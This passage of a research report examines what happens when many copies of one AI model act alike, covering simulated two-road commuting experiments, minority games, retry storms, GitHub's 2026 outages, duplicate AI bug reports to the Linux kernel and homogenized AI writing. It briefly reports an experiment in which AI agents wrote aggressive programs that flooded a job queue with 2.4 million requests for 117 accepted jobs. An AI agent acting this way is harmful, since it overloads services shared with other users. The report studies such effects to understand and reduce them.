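| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 minutes | 70.0 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 minutes | 74.7 minutes |
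| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 minutes | 78.4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92.4 minutes | 89.5 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.7 minutes | 88.8 minutes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.6 minutes | 83.3 minutes |

The warning made trips longer in every row except the one for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna at its default setting, whose agents already avoided the recommended road when given only the tip. In one run with only the tip, 88% of their explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. Reasoning reduced the jam in the older model but caused one in the newer model, so it does not reliably prevent jams.

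The researchers call a run "frozen" if the split averages at least 75 to 25, no more than 20% of agents change roads each day, and the same road has the majority for ten days in a row. No Claude or Gemini run met this definition, but three of the five Claude runs with the warning missed it only because nearly 21% of agents changed roads, and trips in those runs took about 90 minutes. Claude and Gemini agents already tended to avoid the recommended road before any warning. The warning increased the time lost to that bias by 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but it also made the agents steadier, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes.

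The prompt's wording also affected travel times. A more emphatic warning put almost every GPT-5.4 mini agent on one road, with a travel time of 99.8 minutes. One paraphrase left the time unchanged at 95 minutes, while another, which said only that the road might not stay clear, reduced it to 83. Every version of the prompt asked agents to think about how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

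Other experiments confirm that details of how information is presented can determine whether copies crowd together. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 agents running on GPT-4o choose between two identical routes for 40 rounds. When agents could reread the full transcript of their earlier rounds, only about 15% were on the emptier route in a typical round. When they received a compact summary instead, about 40% were, roughly what coin tosses would give. With the transcripts, each route still averaged about nine agents over the whole experiment, so the average load again did not reveal the jams. The best format may also differ between models. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moving around a circle read descriptions of one another's positions.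 Every GPT group synchronized when given numerical summaries, but none did when given histograms. Claude groups showed the reverse when the influence between agents was stronger.

Copies can also spread out after a bad start. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, had 40 agents choose between a route that was quick when empty but clogged easily and a slower one that was less affected by traffic. On the first day all 40 took the quick route and needed 140 minutes, when a lone driver on the other route would have needed 41. After six days they had settled into a lasting split of 15 and 25, with both routes taking 65 minutes. The prompts had made the agents somewhat reluctant to change their habits, so some stayed put while others moved. In a related test in which agents chose when to leave home, they settled more slowly or not at all without this reluctance.

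### Warning only some of the drivers

The warning lengthened trips when every agent received it but shortened them when a minority did. Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to some agents in groups of 20 and the previous day's travel times to the rest. Trips took 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when five did, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty.

About 70% of agents who see travel times take yesterday's emptier road, which is too many, and about 4% of warned agents take it, which is far too few. If 30% of the group receives the warning, the two errors cancel:

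0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.04 ≈ 0.50

With five warned agents out of 20, the actual groups took 65 minutes rather than the predicted 60 or so, because the calculation leaves out daily variation and assumes that neither type of agent behaves differently when the two are mixed. The comparison still shows that copies of one model can share the roads better when they receive different messages, even if both messages are bad for the whole group.

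### When too many agents have the better model

A stronger model can lose its advantage when its copies become common. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* using the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides. Players on the less crowded side gain a point and the rest lose one. Each of the 11 players ran on either Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

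Suppose each weaker agent leans slightly towards a predictable side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share f of the players, the two pulls balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives

Critical share = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Below this share, the stronger agents are usually in the minority and win. Above it, their strong shared preference outweighs the crowd's slight lean even if they are few, so their side is usually the more crowded one and they lose. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from separate parts of the experiment, which gives a critical share of 0.14, or between one and two players out of 11.

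The results fit this explanation well. A single Pro agent outscored its Flash-Lite rivals by 0.11 points per round. With two Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points lower than the Flash-Lite agents. Eleven Pro agents playing together lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 for 11 Flash-Lite agents. Eleven players choosing by coin toss would lose about 0.25, so the weaker model roughly matched chance and the stronger one did worse. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, also found that larger models can use a shared resource less well than smaller ones.

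The experiment was a pilot with one to three runs per setting, so the advantage of a single Pro agent could be luck. The loss with six Pro agents is easier to trust, because six agents that usually act alike will usually form a majority of the 11, whichever side they pick. This would happen even if the stronger model were bad at predicting the crowd, as long as its copies followed the same rule.

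### People on the same roads

People who received the tip and warning shared the roads almost evenly. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online, placed them in 12 groups of 20, and paid a bonus of up to £2 for shorter trips over 40 rounds. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in groups that saw travel times and 61.8 in groups that saw the tip and warning, compared with 62.0 if all 20 people chose roads by coin toss. Trips in GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size took 73 and 96 minutes.

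Like the agents, 47 of the 119 people who answered a question about the tip and warning said they usually took the other road because they expected drivers to switch. Another 38 usually took the road that looked faster, and the rest ignored the report or varied their response. How often each person followed the tip was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and second halves of the game. By contrast, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time. The comparison is not exact, because the people were playing for money and, unlike the agents, were not asked to anticipate others.

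The researchers then put another 240 people on the same roads as GPT-5.4 mini agents. Each of the 24 groups had 20 drivers, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were agents, and every driver received the tip and warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Whole group | Human seats | Agent seats | People taking the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 83% |
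| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 91% |

As long as agents make up no more than half the drivers, people can restore the balance by taking the road the agents avoid. When 15 agents all take one road, the closest the five people can get to balance is to all take the other, which leaves the agents with 80-minute trips and the people with 40-minute trips. The observed times of 80.2 and 43.5 minutes are close to this limit.

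People in the mixed groups knew that some drivers were agents but not how many. Those in groups with five agents guessed on average that 63% of the drivers were automated. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people taking the recommended road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People mostly stayed on a road after a fast day and switched after a slow one, which would lead them to the empty road whether or not they had worked out what the agents were doing.

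The group average of 71 minutes is far better than the 96 that agents took on their own, but the delay was shared unevenly. More than half of the 240 people averaged under 60 minutes, while no agent did. If each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have suffered most of the delay, and everyone who drove for themselves would have gained from it. In all eight sets of groups, traffic was spread less evenly across the roads with 15 agents than with five. However, some sets shared recruitment sessions, and the researchers completed several groups after seeing earlier results, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

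### Flooding a job queue

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate, and one run produced 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. A program that sends a request 30 times a second makes 108,000 requests an hour, so just ten of them would pass 2.4 million in under two and a half hours.

The incentives in this queue probably differ from those on the roads. A driver in a jam gains by doing something different from the others, but an agent that asks for a place once a second will probably wait longer than rivals that ask 30 times a second. In a mixed group, the patient agents would then have a reason to speed up, so competition could still have brought the whole group to the same aggressive tactic, only more slowly.

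The two-road experiment is stronger evidence about sameness because the researchers could change a single sentence and keep everything else the same. Simulated scarcity is useful for this kind of causal test and for comparing a population with a known best result, but it doesn't show how often such jams occur in practice. Real agents have different tasks, more than two options and sometimes prices or waiting times to guide them. Results also differed greatly between models and wordings, so 95 minutes is not an estimate for any real system. The game may also understate the harm from overload. Every driver still gets to work in 100 minutes in the worst jam, whereas an overloaded server can reject requests or stop working.

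## Request surges and retries on live services

The drivers on the simulated roads chose once a day, but when a program fails to reach a web service, it and every other copy of it can try again within seconds. A retry storm is the surge of repeated requests that results when many clients (programs that send requests to a service) retry after a failure.

A request surge begins when many clients call a service at once, for example at nine o'clock, after a software update or after a server restarts. The service can't handle all the requests and rejects some. The rejected clients wait and try again, and those running the same code wait the same length of time, so they retry together.

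Ordinary code around the language model usually handles failed requests, so the model itself plays no part in retries. Anthropic's job-queue experiment was an exception because the agents set up the aggressive programs themselves. A thousand agents running on ten different models would still retry in unison if they all used the same client software, so mixing models would not prevent a retry storm.

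### Why longer waits are not enough

A common remedy is exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, often twice as long. OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents that people reach through chat apps, uses a similar schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, a one-off job that fails because a service is overloaded retries after 30 seconds, then another 60 seconds, then another 5 minutes, and then gives up. The documentation mentions no random element in these waits.

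Suppose 1,000 such jobs all start at nine o'clock and call a service that can handle 200 requests a second and immediately rejects the rest.

| Time after nine o'clock | Requests arriving | Served | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 30 seconds | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| 90 seconds | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| 390 seconds | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The waits between retries get longer by the same amount for every client, so the jobs keep retrying at the same time. The last 200 jobs fail permanently, even though the service was busy for only about four seconds in six and a half minutes. It could have handled about 78,000 requests in those six and a half minutes.

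Jitter adds randomness to the wait. In the simplest version, *full jitter*, each client waits a random time between zero and the full backoff. The 800 jobs rejected at nine o'clock would then return over the next 30 seconds, at about 27 a second, and the service would handle all of them. The clients would send 1,800 requests in total instead of 2,800.

The reference site PHP Dictionary describes two other versions. *Equal jitter* keeps half of the wait fixed and randomises the other half, which guarantees a minimum delay. Here it would fit the 800 retries into 15 seconds, about 53 a second, which the service could still handle. *Decorrelated jitter* bases each random wait on the client's previous one, so the clients' retries spread further apart each time.

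Real clients vary more than those in the example. If some jobs run for five seconds before they fail and others for fifty, their retries will spread out anyway. But a service can also synchronize retries. When a provider gives the time when its rate limit will reset, OpenClaw postpones the retry until then, so clients that receive the same reset time may all retry at once.

Backoff is still useful because it reduces the number of requests. During a ten-minute outage, a client that retries every second sends about 600 requests, while OpenClaw's one-off job retries three times. Jitter spreads requests out without reducing their number, so it won't clear a backlog if new work keeps arriving faster than the service can handle it.

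### GitHub's outages in 2026

Monthly commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, or about 20% a month. The figures come from *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), by GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic software development. The growth comes from the volume of this activity rather than from agents acting alike.

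On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak. A networking component in one data centre hit its limit on simultaneous requests and failed to scale up. Requests backed up until several load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, also hit their limits. The path that many GitHub services use to check who is making a request then slowed and began to fail, which disrupted much of the site. According to Fedorov, the outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes.

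Retries slowed the recovery of the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) found that a hidden bug in a client had "sharply amplified" traffic to one internal authentication endpoint, an address to which programs send one kind of request. The retry loop came from this bug, not from a model's decision.

Engineers stopped the load-balancing software on the overloaded machines and blocked the requests that were triggering retries. Together these steps produced a broad and immediate recovery, and the engineers then let traffic back in gradually. Because they took both steps, it's impossible to tell from the speed of the recovery how much of the load came from retries, and the availability report gives no figure.

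Even if a figure were available, the share due to sameness would depend on the period examined. During the recovery, as in Anthropic's job queue, independent clients sending requests at the same high rate would have been a similar burden. Over the whole day, however, the clients' behaviour was correlated, because one failure set them all looping at about the same time. If the traffic had come from a hundred different client programs, each with an equal share of the clients, and only one program had contained the bug, about 1% of the clients could have looped.

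An update can change every client's behaviour at once, even when nothing has failed. According to GitHub's April availability report (GitHub, 2026), a client update multiplied requests to an internal endpoint by three to four on 9 April. GitHub calls this a contributing factor in delays that affected about 84% of requests for new sessions with Copilot's coding agent, with waits peaking at 54 minutes compared with the usual 15–40 seconds. The main cause was a bug that applied a rate limit to all users instead of only the installation that had exceeded it.

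GitHub's reports on these and three other incidents describe both what started the trouble and how clients behaved.

| Date in 2026 | What started the trouble | Part played by repeated or identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | A rate limit for one installation applied to everyone | A client update used up the limit sooner |
| 5 May | Creating many virtual machines hit an internal rate limit | Backoff did not start, because the software received a response code that did not trigger it |
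| 6 August | A routine update briefly removed capacity from a service near its limit | Machines kept retrying cancelled jobs, which slowed recovery |
| 17 August | Record traffic hit a component that did not scale | A client retry bug slowed recovery |
| 26 August | A burst of events hit a database near its limit | None reported |

Growth appears to have contributed more to the August incidents than identical client behaviour did. Fedorov calls the outages of 6 and 17 August capacity failures "at their core", and GitHub says its shared infrastructure had not kept up with growth in the 26 August incident. In the two incidents where retries played a part, they prolonged an overload that had already begun.

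An incident at GitHub on 27 April was largely a problem of timing. Automated scraping made up 30% of that day's search traffic, all of it within four hours. If the other 70% was spread evenly over the day, search traffic during those hours was about 3.6 times its normal level. Spreading the same scraping over 24 hours would have raised traffic by 43%. The requests came from more than 600,000 internet addresses, but all carried matching information about the sender, which suggests a single operator. GitHub doesn't say whether AI agents were involved, so the incident is poor evidence about identical agents that happen to act alike.

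After the August outages, GitHub began to apply retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to requests between its services. A retry limit caps the attempts at any one request, but attempts can still multiply along a chain of services. If three services in a chain each try up to four times to reach the next, the fourth may receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. A retry budget caps retries as a share of traffic, so under a 10% budget, retries can raise the load by only about a tenth. Variable timeouts make it less likely that clients waiting on a slow service will all time out and retry at the same moment.

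### Agents that wake together

Clients can also send requests at the same time because people choose round times. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*, a draft standard for scheduling agent workflows, notes that developers commonly pick midnight or the top of the hour, which concentrates the load. Default settings can have the same effect. Anthropic's cloud task scheduler runs daily tasks at 9:00 a.m. local time unless the user changes it.

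According to its documentation, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code starts most recurring tasks late so that fewer of them call Anthropic's models at the same moment. The delay is at most half the gap to the next run and never more than 30 minutes. If 10,000 daily tasks were due at nine and their delays were evenly spread, about six would start each second. A task with evenly spaced runs has the same delay every time, so its user can still predict when it will run. One-off tasks run on time unless they are set for the hour or half hour, in which case they start up to 90 seconds early.

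The model itself can add to the crowding when it chooses the time. If a user asks for a reminder in ordinary language, Claude picks a specific hour and minute. Copies that receive the same vague request, such as "remind me in the morning", may well pick the same time.

OpenClaw delays jobs that recur at the top of the hour by up to five minutes. According to its *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, this is to avoid load spikes across many gateways, the programs that run users' agents. With the delay, 12,000 hourly jobs would start at about 40 a second for five minutes instead of all at once. That is still twelve times the rate if they were spread over the full hour. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes an option to turn the delay off.

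OpenClaw adds no automatic delay to daily jobs set for a fixed hour. Its example of a recurring job is a morning briefing at 7:00, so everyone in a time zone who copies it will send requests at about the same time.

The same thing can happen on one person's computer. SynapseAI's *[Feature]: heartbeat* reproduces a request from an OpenClaw user whose agents all woke at once after a restart and queued behind one another. A heartbeat wakes an agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes for most setups. The user asked for jitter or a starting delay, and in the meantime gave seven agents intervals of 120, 113, 107, 97, 89, 83 and 79 minutes.

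This works because no two of these numbers share a factor. The agents with intervals of 79 and 83 minutes wake in the same minute only once every 79 × 83 = 6,557 minutes, or about four and a half days. Some pair among the seven still coincides about every seven hours on average, but two agents waking together create much less load than seven. However, users have to work out such numbers themselves. Later versions of OpenClaw reduce the problem in another way. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates a regular check for only one agent, and that check waits until the agent is idle.

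Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, has a scheduler that times repeating jobs from the moment someone creates the schedule. An hourly job created at 10:17 runs at 11:17, so people who create jobs at different times spread the load without meaning to. The spread would disappear if something reset all the timers together, as the restart did for the OpenClaw user.

GitHub's draft standard sets run times by a fixed rule rather than by chance. It feeds each workflow's full name, including the project it belongs to, into a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns text into a number that looks random. An hourly job runs at the minute given by the remainder when that number is divided by 60. The same workflow always runs at the same minute, but copies of it in different projects usually run at different minutes. All the copies follow the same rule but apply it to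 their own names, much like the reasoning agents that used their separate identifiers to make separate choices.

The draft still leaves some crowding. Jobs that run "every 2 days" all start at exactly midnight. For daily jobs, the method assigns about seven times as many jobs to each of 24 early-morning minutes as an even spread would. Of 10,000 daily jobs, about 48 would start in each of those minutes, which is far better than all 10,000 starting at midnight.

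These measures show that developers expect synchronised agents to cause problems. None of the documents reports how large the spikes were before or after the change, so they are weaker evidence of damage than an outage report.

### Reviewers' attention as limited capacity

GitHub responded to its growth partly by adding more than 3 million processor cores. The people who maintain open-source software have no comparable way to add experienced reviewers. Every bug report takes some of the maintainers' attention, even if it turns out to be false or already known.

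In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and leads its development, wrote that AI reports had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". In the announcement, which the news site LWN covered in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, he attributed the "enormous duplication" to "different people finding the same things with the same tools". He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

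In response, the Linux kernel project changed its documentation to tell people who find a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because in the security team's experience such bugs surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". If several researchers can find a bug that quickly, an attacker with the same tools probably can too, so secrecy offers little protection. The project still asks reporters to withhold the code that triggers the bug and say only that it is available.

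The number of duplicate reports is better evidence of sameness than the total number of reports. Suppose 50 people each report one bug from 1,000 they could find. If each person is equally likely to find any of the bugs, independently of the others, they will report about 49 different bugs, with one duplicate. If their tools all lead them to the same ten bugs, they will report about ten, with 40 duplicates. Reviewers receive 50 reports in both cases, so they can't tell the cases apart from the total.

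Duplicate bug reports don't prove that a shared model is responsible. Some bugs are easier to find than others, so people using different tools, or no AI at all, might also report the same ones. Researchers may also examine the same recently changed files, or all start searching when a new tool comes out. Torvalds and the kernel documentation describe maintainers' experiences but give no counts. A stronger test would check whether two people using the same tool report the same bug more often than two people using different tools.

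False reports are a separate burden. In an undated post, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh) complained of receiving several AI-generated reports a week that were wrong because the tool had misread the code. His complaint concerns the quality and volume of the reports. It is little evidence of harm from agents acting the same way, because a hundred different false reports would waste at least as much time as a hundred copies of one.

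Torvalds argued that the private list made the duplication worse because reporters couldn't see one another's reports. On a public list, reporters can check whether a bug is already known before writing, which moves some of the work of spotting duplicates from maintainers to reporters. A public list helps less when several people find the same bug within hours and send their reports before any of them has checked the list.

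## How similar output narrows the pool of shared content

A duplicate story or tutorial adds little to the pool of shared content, however good it is. It may burden nobody, because the web has room for both copies, unlike a duplicate bug report, which takes up a reviewer's time. But a reader who wants a new plot, a search tool that summarises opinions and a developer who gathers training text for the next model all depend on variety in the texts.

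Suppose a story can have any of 100 plots. If fifty writers each pick one with equal odds, they will produce about 40 different plots, and the next writer has a 60% chance of adding a new one. If fifty copies of a model each pick the same plot 80% of the time and divide the other 20% evenly among the rest, they will produce about ten different plots, and the next copy has an 18% chance of adding a new one.

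The independent-choice benchmark does not detect this loss, just as it did not when every agent chose server A, because the copies already draw independently. The loss appears only when the copies are compared with people, whose favourites differ. Studies of text therefore need a human baseline, and some lack one.

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev measured how much new content each additional essay brought to a collection, using 2,200 college admissions essays. Essays by people added more than essays by GPT-4, and the gap widened as the collection grew. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that the human essays contributed roughly two to eight times as much as GPT-4's.

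### Better stories that are more alike

In these studies the model wrote whole essays. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested what happens when the model only supplies ideas. They randomly assigned 293 people to three groups and asked each person to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, one could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and one could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning which writers had had access to AI.

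Novelty ratings rose 5.4% when writers had access to one idea and 8.1% when they had access to five. Usefulness ratings, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story, rose 3.7% and 9.0%. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

To compare the stories with one another, Doshi and Hauser used *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**:

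Similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Doshi and Hauser multiplied it by 100 and compared each story with the average of the other stories in its group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one idea and by 0.72 when they had access to five. These increases were modest, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. The extra ideas all came from the same model and did little to reduce the effect. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer gains by accepting help, but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

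Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and on how people use it. Padmakumar and He (2023) found in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* that essays were more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. InstructGPT's suggestions also varied less than those of GPT-3, which had no such tuning. This fits the evidence that preference training makes a model's output less varied.

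AI help can also make each text more varied while shifting the whole collection in one direction. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories combined an average of 4.1 genres when AI did more of the creative work, compared with 3.5 when it wasn't used. But the writers also drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction.

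Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model revise 1,375 student essays in three ways. Differences in how the essays held together shrank by 70–78%, but the range of perspectives grew. The essays' depth of argument also varied more when the prompt asked for specific improvements. Another language model scored these features, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

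### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the largest claims about sameness. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and used 100 to test more than 70 models. One request was for a metaphor about time, and another was for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, mentions a third, for a 30-word essay on global warming.

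Jiang and colleagues report detailed results for 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

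The paper's best-known example is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, which seemed to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings of answers. Scores from models that rate other models' answers, including those that developers use in preference training, matched the human ratings less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good. A scoring model that favors one of two equally good answers could train a chatbot to stop giving the other.

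Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged the paper's central evidence. They put the time prompt to 15 mostly newer models and re-examined answers from 43 of the original models. A two-dimensional plot of the new answers captured at most 41% of their variation, and losing that much variation can make scattered answers look clustered. They then used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones, while weavers appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones rather than two clusters.

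This correction doesn't make the answers more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the shares pᵢ of the different metaphors as

Effective number of metaphors = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equally common metaphors would give a score of 2. Counting every metaphor in the new answers gives 6.2, but some models offered several. Answers that committed to a single metaphor score 1.86, so they were more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. However, time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this result overstates how similar the answers were on the other topics.

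Their other main objection is to the comparison with unrelated requests, because two answers to one request share a topic, a language and a format even when their ideas differ. Each answer's vector can be split into a part that all the answers share and a part that is its own. If the shared part supplies 70% of the squared length, two answers with nothing else in common will still have a similarity of 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the actual similarity between pairs of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.72 when they identified different ideas by grouping the vectors, and 0.70 when they had a language model read the answers.

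| Pairs of answers to one request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, identified by grouping | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, identified by reading | 54% | 20% |

The figures for all pairs come from a test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Even so, those pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The models therefore repeat ideas, but much of the similarity Jiang and colleagues reported comes from answering the same request. In the current version of their paper, they acknowledge that unrelated requests show only the scale of the measure and are not a matched baseline.

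Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that different instructions can spread the answers out. When the prompt asked for the startling imagery of a poet, for instance, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

People have also described time as a river since antiquity, but neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

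*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by language models with human stories from a Reddit forum where people write to prompts. The study used 44 prompts with two human stories each, and ten models wrote two stories for every prompt. Judges read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by a model, human judges picked a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time.

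D K and Hatzel extended the comparison to all the stories with an automatic method that agreed with the human judges in 82% of cases. Given a human story, the method picked the other human story as the more similar one, over a model's, only 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both were equally similar. For most of the larger models, it matched a model's story to another by the same model 80–90% of the time. This suggests that a model tends to write something close to the average human story, which resembles each person's story more than those stories resemble one another. The result also fits the repeated titles in Anthropic's writers' workshop.

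### How text length distorts the measure

Embeddings respond to more than ideas. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026), the test case was Liu's own earlier finding that conservative users' comments on a Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments on another had changed much less. The finding rested on the average similarity between all pairs of comments. For n vectors of length 1 that add up to **s**, this average is

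Average similarity = (|**s**|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

When n is large, this is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector, so anything the texts have in common raises it. With DeBERTa, the embedding model in the original study, the vectors for long texts share a direction whatever the texts are about. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first ten words and, separately, to their first 150. The average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, a difference eight times the change the original study had reported.

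The false result came mostly from changes in comment length. Conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which lowered their measured similarity. The comments then stopped shrinking, so the similarity stopped falling. A trend line fitted to the earlier years predicted a further fall, and the gap between predicted and actual similarity looked like a move towards sameness. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, unrelated to the original discussion, 81% of the reported difference between the two groups remained.

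Liu and Shu checked 31 similarity studies and rated ten as having a medium or higher risk of this error. Most of the ten track changes over time, and text length often drifts over time too. Liu and Shu found no such risk in the 14 studies that used a more suitable kind of embedding model to compare texts from a single point in time. *Artificial Hivemind* uses that kind of model and compares answers to the same request, so length is probably a smaller problem for it than the missing human baseline.

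Doshi and Hauser's result held with three other embedding models. Stories written with access to one AI idea were still more alike than unaided ones. But a common correction reversed the result. It subtracts the average of all the stories' vectors from each vector, then rescales what remains to length 1. The AI-assisted stories lay close to the average, so the subtraction left short vectors, and rescaling them turned small differences between the stories into large ones.

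### Same code, different methods

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in software than in prose. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 public programs that contestants wrote between 2019 and mid-2026 for 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so a change in the mix of topics can't explain why the programs become more alike.

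Programmers' choice of random seed has become much less varied since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's "random" draws so that others can reproduce its results. Most programmers treat the value as unimportant, but 42 was already popular because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release, and rose by 1.2 points a month afterwards.

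To test whether contestants' methods had also converged, Burtch hid the seeds and compared each contest's programs in two ways. The first compared the literal code by counting words and word pairs, and the second compared the approach using an embedding model designed to find code by its purpose. In a trial with artificial programs, the embedding model grouped programs that used the same method even when their variable names differed, whereas the word counts grouped programs that shared variable names.

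| Change after ChatGPT's release | Literal code | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between programs, per month | −0.0017 | −0.0007, not significant |
| Number of independent directions of variation, per month | −0.16 | +0.04, not significant |
| Distance from rivals' programs among experienced contestants, by early 2026 | −0.032 | −0.002, not significant |

The monthly figures are changes relative to the earlier trend. In every row, the literal code became more alike but the approach did not. Newcomers who rely on AI can't explain this, because the last row includes only people who had competed before ChatGPT. The extra volume of code can't explain it either, because Burtch compared averages within contests and counted the directions of variation in equal-sized samples.

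Variable names and routine steps such as loading and plotting data converged the most. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge. Burtch suggests that contestants tell their AI assistant which method to use and leave the details to it, so the details come out the same.

The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that code converged. The margin of error for the average distance between approaches includes a fall as large as the one in literal code. This measure also uses the correction that reversed Doshi and Hauser's result, although the count of directions does not. Approaches were slightly more alike in contests where more of the code appeared to come from AI, and this effect was about half the size of the one for literal code. Kaggle rewards people for finding a method their rivals have missed. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, where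 nobody gains by being original.

College applicants show the opposite pattern. In *Impersonal Statements*, a study of essays by 83,160 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release, word choice became more varied while ideas and themes became more alike. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose that language models generally have this effect on writing. Burtch's account could explain both cases if applicants let the model choose the theme as well as the words. But before-and-after comparisons like this one are also the most likely to be distorted by changes in text length.

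### Which topics disappear

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared base models with the finished versions developers release to look for missing content, which an overall similarity score can't identify. They gave eight model families 64 versions of a request for a solution to climate change, ran each 50 times, and sorted the suggestions into 48 topics.

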